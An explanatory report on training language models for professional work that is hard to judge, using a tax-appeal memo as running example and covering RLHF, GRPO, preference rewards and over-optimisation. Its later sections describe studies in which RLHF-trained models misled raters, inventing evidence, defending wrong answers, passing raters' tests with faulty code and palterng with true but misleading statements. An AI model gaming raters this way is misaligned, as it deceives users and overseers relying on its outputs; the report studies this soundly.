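# Expert feedback for training AI on professional work whose quality is hard to judge

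## Work that is hard to judge, and how models are trained

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers train them in stages, and the later stages need a steady supply of judgments about which outputs are good. Another program can judge a sum or a piece of software, but no program can judge much of the writing that professionals do, such as legal advice, hospital discharge summaries or business plans. For that writing, developers turn to domain experts, who trained in the profession and practise it. Expert feedback is anything these experts contribute to the training, from a score out of ten to a marked-up draft.

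Suppose a small manufacturer receives a tax assessment that it thinks is wrong and asks its law firm what to do. A model drafts a two-page advice memo. The memo reads well, gets the facts right, explains the disputed rule in plain English and recommends negotiating with the tax office before paying for an appeal. But it doesn't mention that the client has thirty days from the date of the assessment to file an appeal, that eleven of them have gone, or that negotiating does not extend the deadline. A client who follows the advice will probably lose the right to appeal while waiting for a reply.

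Such a memo is hard to judge partly because the rater may lack the expertise. Nothing on the two pages is false, so a careful layperson could check every sentence and find no fault. The fault is an omission, and only someone who already knows that tax appeals have deadlines would look for it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes the same problem in financial services, where a model rewrites users' queries before searching a large store of documents. Only a subject expert can tell whether a rewrite is good, because that depends on regulatory nuance and the institution's own vocabulary.

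Checking work also takes time. A tax lawyer would catch the omission, but she would have to open the assessment letter, find its date, look up the rule and its exceptions, and count the days. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and that some proposals take years to check. It takes a long study to find out whether a diet is good for people, for example, though anyone can invent one in a minute. The manufacturer will learn what was wrong with its memo months later, when a tribunal rejects the appeal.

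Competent people also hold different standards. Suppose the model adds the deadline. One partner wants it in the first line, with a flat instruction to file now. Another thinks an advice memo should lay out the options and leave the choice to the client. Both are good lawyers, but they would mark the same draft differently. Feedback is usually formalized as a function from an output to a verdict. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, acknowledges that this may fail to capture the contradictory feedback different people can give on one output.

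These causes need different remedies. A developer can hire lawyers if its raters lack expertise, and can try to use each hour of the lawyers' work better if they lack time. When two good lawyers disagree, neither remedy helps, and somebody has to decide whose standard the model should learn.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a spectrum from crisp, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, to fuzzy, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. The distinction comes from a 2024 essay on Jan Leike's blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. The paper also singles out fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so that even experts' approval is poor evidence of quality. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language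 Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) draws a related line between work too difficult for any human to judge and work that a few people can judge well, but not as fast as models produce it. The tax memo is the second kind, as is most of the professional work discussed here. In this report, "hard-to-judge work" means work that has no automatic test of quality and needs expertise, time or both to judge soundly.

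An expert who can judge a memo may still be unable to write down how she does it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that a person uses in judging or acting but cannot fully put into words. His example, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), was a familiar face, which people can pick out of a crowd without being able to explain how. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, which is easy to judge but very hard to specify. The memo can be hard both to judge and to specify, since an experienced partner may feel that something is off before she has worked out what is missing.

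### Tasks that a program can check

A verifiable task is one whose output a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek checked the output of a model that reasons at length before it answers. The model had to put its final answer to a maths problem in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases.

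Reinforcement learning needs many verdicts like these. The model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The run behind R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, used 16 outputs for each of 32 questions at every step, for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million outputs in total. A program can score them for roughly the cost of the electricity, while a lawyer who spent ten minutes on each would need nearly 900,000 hours.

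Andrej Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that a model can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts, and have an automated process reward each one. Memo-writing meets the first two conditions, since a model can draft the same advice a thousand times, but it lacks an automated reward. For tasks like this, Karpathy thinks developers have to fall back on imitation or hope that skill learned on verifiable tasks carries over.

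Wei proposes what he calls verifier's law: the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The five properties he lists as helpful are that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by quality. The memo lacks the first because lawyers disagree about what makes a memo good, and the next two because lawyers are few and check slowly. It also lacks the fourth if the rater is a layperson. The memo does better than the maths problem on the fifth, because a final answer in maths is only right or wrong, while one memo can be somewhat better than another. An expert can often say which of two memos is better, and much of the training described below relies on such comparisons.

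Wei supports his law by noting that most benchmarks (standard test sets for AI) have been easy to verify and that models have gone on to solve them. This record fits the law, but it contains few hard-to-judge tasks on which the law could have failed because, as Wei himself says, benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *benchmarking real work*, argues that tasks that are easy to score also make good training environments, so benchmarks built from them tend to overstate what models can do elsewhere.

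A program can also approve work that isn't what the developer wanted. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls correctness signals in maths and code unambiguous and hard to exploit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, agrees about exact-match maths but warns that for other tasks the check is only a stand-in for the goal. Its examples include search, where a score based on word overlap with a reference answer can reward an imprecise extract. Similarly, a program could easily check that the memo contains a date, but a model trained on that check would learn to put dates in memos whether or not the memos were good.

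A program can check some parts of professional work, such as whether a cited case exists or whether the interest on a tax bill is calculated correctly. The rest is hard to check. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) lists clinical advice, scientific exposition and creative writing as tasks to which program-based checkers do not apply.

### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining. The developer gathers an enormous amount of text, most of it scraped from the web, and trains the model to predict each next token (a word or part of one). DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath DeepSeek-R1, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge but teaches it very little about what a user wants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example in which a strong pretrained model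 is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and an international convention on plant varieties. Because a model at this stage simply continues a document, it might well follow the manufacturer's email with another email.

The next stage is fine-tuning on examples, also called supervised or instruction fine-tuning. The developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers so that it learns to produce such answers itself. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard around the time of ChatGPT's release, used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models. Lambert describes this stage as teaching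 the question-and-answer format and some basic skills. The model learns by imitation, and Guo and colleagues object that the human examples limit what it can achieve. Legal memos are also expensive to use as examples, because somebody competent has to write each one.

In the third stage, raters choose between answers instead of writing them. They see two or more answers to the same request and say which they prefer, and their recorded choices are called preference data. The developer then uses this data to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer with a single number, so that answers raters would prefer get higher scores. (The mathematics of this step, and what it loses, are covered later.) In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert says that developers use preferences when there is no right answer, and that people can reliably pick the better of two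 answers with much less skill than they would need to write it. He illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. He is surely right about the poems, but if the answers are two tax memos, one of which omits the deadline, the claim holds only if the rater knows some tax law.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from the starting model. The combination of preference data, a reward model and reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When a program replaces the reward model, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

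Lambert gives each stage of training a different role. Fine-tuning on examples teaches format and lays the base for following instructions. Preference training mostly teaches style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Verifiable rewards raise performance in domains where a program can check the work. None of these stages directly targets an error like a missing filing deadline, which is a matter of substance in a domain where no program can check the work.

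The developer usually collects the examples and preference data once and does not update them as the model changes. Training recipes have become much more elaborate since InstructGPT. For several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, the developer first trained a set of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4), mostly by heavy reinforcement learning in separate domains. A single student model then learned from all the specialists, using answers that the student wrote itself. The basic ingredients are the same, and training a specialist in legal advice would still require a way to score its memos.

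### From scores to training

Many of the schemes for using expert feedback rely on one algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. The model writes a group of G outputs to the same prompt, and each output i receives a reward r_i. The algorithm then works out how far each output stands above or below the rest of its group:

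A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / standard deviation(r_1, …, r_G)

The result, A_i, is called the advantage. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely, with limits on how much a single update can change the model. In the basic version, every token of an output gets the same advantage, so the good and bad sentences of a memo become more or less likely together. The older method, proximal policy optimization, compared each output's score with the prediction of an extra model, typically about as large as the one being trained. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves the computing resources the extra model would need.

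Suppose the model writes four drafts of the tax memo. Three are smooth but omit the deadline, and the fourth includes it in a clumsy paragraph. A lay rater gives the smooth drafts 7 out of 10 each and the clumsy one 5. The mean is 6.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each smooth draft has an advantage of about +0.58 and the fourth has −1.73. A tax lawyer gives the same drafts 3, 3, 3 and 9, which changes the advantages to −0.58 for each smooth draft and +1.73 for the one with the deadline. The same formula therefore moves the model toward the smooth drafts with the lay rater's scores and toward the draft with the deadline with the lawyer's. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the gap, so the lay rater's two-point difference affects training as much as the lawyer's six-point difference. If the lay rater had given all four drafts a 7, every advantage would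 be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

GRPO works the same way whatever the source of the scores. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), the main difficulty when a program does the scoring is that correct answers may be rare, so the model has to search widely before it finds something to reinforce. With hard-to-judge work, the difficulty is the score itself. Any score that training optimises in place of the expert's own verdict is a proxy reward, and the model may find ways to raise it that no expert would endorse. Past some point, the proxy keeps rising while quality as judged by the expert falls, which is called over-optimisation. Because of this risk, Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models when training DeepSeek-R1 on maths and code. They did use them for general requests, but only in the last 400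 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. They name writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build.

Since experts cannot score millions of outputs, developers often use a model judge, a language model that grades outputs instead of a person. For DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward, DeepSeek-V3 produced the preference data by judging each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled because judges can favour a position. The developers averaged the verdicts and kept the roughly 66,000 pairs with a clear result. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that judges asked for one overall verdict often reduce a complex judgement to a coarse signal, which is one reason to give them a rubric, a list of criteria to score against. A model judge solves the problem of time, but it doesn't supply missing expertise unless it has already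 learned to check for the deadline, and most of what it has learned comes from its own pretraining text.

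## What scraped text and fixed datasets leave out

Suppose a tax lawyer writes the manufacturer's memo properly. She advises the client to file an appeal within the remaining nineteen days and negotiate afterwards. Her first draft recommended negotiating straight away, but she deleted it after checking the date on the assessment letter. She had also phoned the client and learned that its bank was about to review a loan, so a long dispute would be dangerous even if the client won. Neither the deleted draft nor the phone call is in the finished memo. A model trained to predict the memo's words learns her conclusion but very little about how she reached it.

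In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) describe web text as the compressed result of a much longer thought process. To test whether the missing part matters, they had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, add to mathematical web pages the background knowledge and reasoning that the writers had left out. They then continued pretraining a small model on the expanded pages. It solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a standard test set, compared with 5.7% for the same model trained on the raw pages. Training on step-by-step paraphrases of the pages brought the score to 19.4%, so paraphrasing alone produced more than two-thirds of the gain.

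Legal texts have similar gaps. While developing *LegalOne*, a family of models for Chinese law, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that judicial and scholarly documents often leave their logic implicit or fragmented, so they had another model write out the reasoning. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) applies the idea to open-ended writing, working backwards from a good text to a train of thought that could have produced it. This works best when the missing steps can be inferred from the text, as they mostly can in maths. A model could work out a sensible reason for putting the filing deadline first, but it could not infer the bank loan. Asking the lawyer would help, although experts tend to skip steps when they explain their own work.

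Finished documents also rarely record what happened next. For example, people don't go back to an advice memo to add that the tribunal dismissed the appeal. Court judgments do set out the facts, reasons and result together, but the judge describes the facts after deciding the case, so the description can hint at the outcome. For *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), which covers UK employment tribunals, experts searched the judgments in the test set for language that gave the outcome away, because a model could use such hints instead of legal reasoning, while the manufacturer's lawyer has to give her advice without them.

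Most legal advice memos never reach the web because lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, as doctors do their patients. Some AI companies are now trying to buy this kind of material. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a WIRED report on brokers who offer companies between $350,000 and $1.8 million for internal documents, emails and chat messages. Stenlund (2026), in *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl*, links the demand to AI assistants that carry out work tasks on their own, and asks who has the right to sell such files. Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes* describes how a journalist was approached for the working material behind finished articles. The brokers say public data is exhausted, but they have an interest in saying so, and the prices they offer are evidence of demand, not that the data improves models. Still, a law firm's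 files would contain rejected drafts and client emails, which the web mostly lacks.

Developers can also commission the work from experts. For *PLawBench* (2026), a test of practical legal work, 39 legal experts wrote queries and reference answers, spending an average of three hours on each item. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that many medical studies use models to generate training examples because expert annotation is costly. Some of these studies start from a small set of examples that experts prepared.

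Another option is to record experts while they work. In *FigmaTrace*, Deshpande, Fujinuma and colleagues (2026) point out that a collection of finished designs lets a model learn what a good design looks like but not the decisions that led to it. They recorded over 200 hours of designers working in Figma, a design program, and trained four models on part of the recordings. Their best model's accuracy at choosing the next step rose from 82.7% to 99.1% on one test of operating phone apps, but fell from 26.0% to 19.3% on a test of open-ended navigation, which gives no step-by-step instructions. Of the other three models, two improved on the navigation test and one got slightly worse. These tests measure whether a model clicks in the right place, not whether it produces good designs. The recordings also contain little about the designers' reasons, since only 0.6% of the material shows them writing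 notes or documenting their decisions.

### Good and bad work without labels

The web contains careful, careless and outdated legal articles. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting all of them, and the text doesn't label which ones a senior partner would approve. Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* describes general-purpose training as aiming at a "best average", and reports that Figma collects "great" and "good" examples from its own designers to train its models further. The writer Scott Young thinks that people acquire taste mainly by seeing good and bad examples along with a mentor's reactions to them. Pretraining data includes plenty of examples, but it lacks the reactions that people never put into words.

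Developers filter the text they scrape, usually with automatic scores. Li and colleagues limited legal documents to those from the past five years. They also dropped web pages that an automatic rater scored low for educational value, and any text with a perplexity above 30. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and high values often indicate garbled writing. The memo that omits the deadline would probably pass all of these filters, because it is recent, clear and easy to predict.

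### Why expert examples go stale

Now suppose that the developer solves these problems by paying tax lawyers for a thousand excellent memos, with the client's letters and the lawyers' reasons attached. Fine-tuning on them minimises

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})]

where x is the client's request, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the lawyer's memo, and p is the probability that the model gives to each token. The model therefore practises predicting each of the lawyer's words with her earlier words in front of it. When it writes for a real client, it has only its own earlier words to go on. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, describe this as a mismatch between training and use.

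Suppose all thousand memos open with the deadline. The model learns to continue well from such an opening, but with a new client it sometimes begins by recommending negotiation. None of the lawyers began that way, so no example shows a writer realising partway through that negotiation won't suspend the deadline, and going back to fix the opening. The model continues with a sensible paragraph about how to approach the tax office, then one about costs, and never mentions the deadline.

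The training helps, and the next version of the model usually includes the deadline. But now it counts the thirty days from when the letter arrived instead of from the date printed on it. The lawyers never made that mistake, so their memos contain correct dates but no explanation of why counting from arrival is wrong. More training on the same memos mostly reinforces what the model already does well. Old ratings have the same weakness, since a comparison of two drafts that both omit the deadline doesn't help in choosing between two drafts that calculate it differently.

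*TMS* (2026) describes the general problem that fixed examples match a model less and less as the model changes. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) adds that a fixed set of worked solutions can push a model towards wording it would almost never produce itself.

Robotics researchers met this problem first. In 2011 Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, a method that lets the learner act, asks an expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, adapted it to models that repair software. A weaker model started each repair, and a stronger one took over at a random point and finished it. In one case the weaker model had failed to find the bug for 29 turns before the stronger one took over and fixed it. The researchers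 kept the repairs that passed the software's tests and trained the weaker model only on the stronger one's part. It then fixed 13 to 14% more bugs, in relative terms, than when it was trained on repairs the stronger model had done from start to finish. The gain was modest, and the study used verifiable tasks and a model as the expert.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison, also from a verifiable domain, in which a model was trained to write shorter solutions to maths problems. When the training examples were drawn afresh from the current model, its solutions became much shorter and stayed accurate. With the same training objective but a fixed set of examples, they became only a little shorter and accuracy fell substantially.

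Fixed examples can still teach a model things that its own attempts can't. If none of the model's drafts mentions a deadline, reinforcement learning has no good draft to reward, but a lawyer's memo at least shows the model that deadlines belong there. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, lists this among the main uses of expert demonstrations. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) also notes that the model's own data isn't always best, partly because a teacher's guidance can become unreliable when it continues from a student's work. As a compromise, *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) proposes rewriting expert answers in wording closer to the model's own. That should make the memos easier to learn from, but they still won't contain the miscounted deadline.

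### Fine-tuning on authors' complete works

The best evidence against this pessimism comes from fiction and literary non-fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned models only on finished, published books, and trained writers preferred the models' writing to their peers' work.

The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes (the Master of Fine Arts is the usual top qualification in creative writing). The writers produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Their instructions contained 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the new excerpt should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. In a second condition, the researchers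 fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors from the original 50. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the model to turn the description back into the passage. They left the original passages that the human writers had been asked to emulate out of the training data.

The 28 writers, who never saw their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. They made 10,920 judgments. In the results below, an odds ratio above 1 favours the AI and one below 1 favours the human writers.

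| Readers and question | Prompted models, odds ratio | Fine-tuned models, odds ratio | Fine-tuned models, predicted share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, writing quality | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
| MFA-trained, match to author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
| General, writing quality | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |
| General, match to author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 80% |

The experts' verdict on quality reversed, though a 58% share of wins is a narrower lead than a reader might infer from the odds ratio. The general readers had preferred the AI's writing from the start, so their ratings alone would not have revealed what the experts disliked. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion study with a smaller lay panel, found that lay judges mostly cited flow and clarity, while experts discussed narrative voice and whether the literary devices served the meaning.

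The amount of data doesn't seem to explain the change. The size of an author's output had almost no relation to how well the fine-tuned model did, and the median cost was $81 per author. Fine-tuning changed the style, including the clichés. A program for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Some of the blandness may not have come from scraped text, since *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) finds that the training after pretraining makes a model's writing more predictable. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning on authors' books reactivates text stored during pretraining, so the fine-tuning probably worked largely by selecting from what GPT-4o had already learned.

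This is strong evidence that a fixed set of finished texts, with no rejected drafts, can teach expert-level prose. But the instructions told each writer and model what the excerpt should contain. For the memo, the equivalent would be telling the model to give the filing date and then recommend negotiation, and judging only the writing. Leaving out the deadline is a failure to decide what to say, which the study didn't test. The study also used only one round of fine-tuning, so it didn't test whether the books would remain useful for training later versions of the model.

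Bland prose and the unlabelled mixture of good and bad work therefore come mostly from poor selection, and a better-chosen fixed dataset can fix much of both problems cheaply. The missing context is largely a selection problem too, but a much more expensive one to fix. A fixed dataset can include the client's letters, the deleted draft and the tribunal's decision if somebody records them and has the right to share them, but it can't include reasons that the lawyer never put into words.

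A fixed dataset can't include corrections for the model's latest mistakes, because nobody can collect them before the next version makes those errors. Even so, the expert's own text may not need replacing. Cai and colleagues trained a model on a fixed set of expert poems in two ways. Plain imitation produced poems that beat the experts' in 5.9% of comparisons judged by GPT-5. In the other method, a critic compared each new poem with the expert's and tried to identify the expert's, and the model earned a reward whenever the critic chose wrongly. The critic kept training alongside the model, and the win rate rose to 25.0%. Fresh poems alone weren't enough, since three rounds of training the model to prefer the expert's poem to its own latest attempt reached only 5.1%. The critic had to keep learning what still separated the model's work from the experts'. With the tax memo, it would have to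 detect that the date is now there but wrong, which a critic that has learned only what good memos look like could easily miss.

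## What preference ratings record and what they lose

Suppose a developer shows raters two drafts of the manufacturer's memo. Draft A is polished but omits the filing deadline, and draft B includes the deadline in a clumsy paragraph. Each rater clicks on the draft they prefer. Before the developer can train on those clicks, it has to turn them into a score for each draft. Developers usually do this with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

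### From clicks to rewards

The Bradley-Terry model gives every output a number, its reward r. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The formula also works in reverse, so a developer who knows what share P of raters chose A can calculate the difference:

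r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 60% of raters prefer the polished memo, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The reward model has to learn these numbers. Training adjusts it so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices raters made. Often only one person has rated a given pair, so the model has to estimate the 60% from many similar pairs, in which memos like draft A tend to win.

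Reinforcement learning can magnify a reward difference as small as 0.41. In the idealised version of RLHF, the trained model produces each output with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the model originally wrote drafts like A and B equally often. With β = 1, it ends up writing A 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred A. With β = 0.1, it writes A about 58 times as often as B, or 98% of the time, even though four in ten raters preferred B, the memo with the deadline.

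### What a click leaves out

A preference rating doesn't record the rater's reason. One rater may have chosen draft A for its plain English, another because it promised to save legal fees, and a third because the paragraphs were short. The reward model has to infer the reason from what the winning answers have in common. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, taste, the rater's culture and the design of the rating page among the things that the model compresses into one number.

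The click doesn't record how much better the preferred draft was either. Some rating pages ask for this, and early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale, but Lambert says almost everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a size for the difference between two drafts, but that size measures how far raters agree. If 95% of raters prefer a memo without a typo to the same memo with one, the difference in reward is about 2.9. That is seven times the difference between drafts A and B, even though the missing deadline could lose the client its appeal.

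The formula also leaves out who made each choice. A 60% share for A could come from a hundred equally informed raters who found the choice close, or from sixty laypeople who all chose A and forty tax lawyers who all chose B, and the rewards would be identical. Adding a few experts to the pool may not help much. If 80% of the raters are laypeople and 20% are lawyers, and 70% of the laypeople but only 5% of the lawyers choose A, then A still wins with 57%. The developer would have to record who made each choice and give the lawyers' choices more weight.

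Finally, suppose both drafts omit the deadline. The rater picks the better-written one, and the record looks just like a choice between two excellent memos. Some rating pages allow a tie, but a tie between two good memos looks the same as a tie between two useless ones. The reward calculation can't distinguish these cases either, because it uses only the difference between the two rewards, and adding 5 to both leaves that difference unchanged. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each request, however many comparisons the developer collects. GRPO also ignores that constant because it subtracts the group's average reward, so if every draft in a group omits the deadline, training still reinforces the smoothest ones.

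### Over-optimisation

The reward model also makes mistakes of its own, and reinforcement learning tends to produce answers that exploit them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the damage in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

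One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell, closely following the formula

R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones (it is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical measure), and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at d = a/2b, and by d = a/b all the improvement is gone. The researchers chose this formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and fell in a similar way but followed a slightly different formula. In the researchers' setup, penalizing drift worked much like stopping the training early, though they warn that this may depend on the settings.

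The fall suggests that the small model's errors follow a pattern, since simple random error probably can't explain it. If the small model's score were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, harder selection would partly select for noise, but the gold score would keep rising slowly. For example, a reward model might learn that good memos have clear headings and then give its highest score to a memo that is mostly headings.

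*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that methods that train the language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, over-optimise too. More data helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in the human role and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, that 500-fold increase in data would bring only about 40% more improvement. The plain logarithm fits nearly as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but a straight line fits badly. They also derive a rule that the permitted drift during optimisation, measured by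 KL divergence, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

This is mildly encouraging for anyone who can afford only a few thousand comparisons from lawyers, because a rival with a hundred times as many has a smaller advantage than one would expect. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

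In these gold-model experiments, the gold model is right by definition. With real raters, there is a second gap, between what they approve of and what is actually good, and more ratings from the same people won't close it. For example, a million ratings from laypeople would make it possible to predict very accurately which tax memo laypeople like, but not necessarily which memo is good.

### When raters approve wrong answers

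Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this second gap with tasks that had known answers, so that they could check the raters as well as the model. In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

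For the reading task, the researchers trained the model against two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests themselves.

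| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The model's answers were barely more correct after training. In the first row, raters were less accurate than if they had guessed at random. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, while its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the raters' own tests. Raters spent the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and slightly longer than before on the programs, so they were not putting in less effort.

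The common claim that this study shows ordinary RLHF teaches models to deceive now looks too strong. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. In those examples, neither the model nor the reward model had the information needed to identify the right answer, so the model could learn little beyond how to sound right.

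Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. They also switched to a newer language model and made other changes. When they restored the missing-text faults in this new setup, accuracy barely improved, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result seems fragile as well as inflated. They didn't repeat the human study, the task-specific version or the programming task, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

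The original study is therefore weak evidence about a well-run training pipeline, but its faulty setup is realistic for hard-to-judge work. A reward model that has no access to the passage is in much the same position as a lay rater who has never opened the assessment letter and wouldn't know what to look for in it. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model writing a tax memo normally does have the letter. Still, the original study and the repair both suggest that a model learns to be right when the reward depends on being right. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness, the model's answers improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

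*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides evidence that doesn't depend on those bugs. It compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to leave a false impression). Draft A does something close to paltering, because every sentence in it is true but the client comes away thinking there is time to negotiate.

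### Length, confidence, flattery and familiar phrasing

Raters who can't check the substance of an answer still have to choose, so they judge by features they can see. Length is the best-known example, and models trained on preferences often become verbose. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also warns of prefix bias, in which the beginning of an answer influences the choice too much. It describes verbosity and formatting habits as easier to detect and reduce than flattery.

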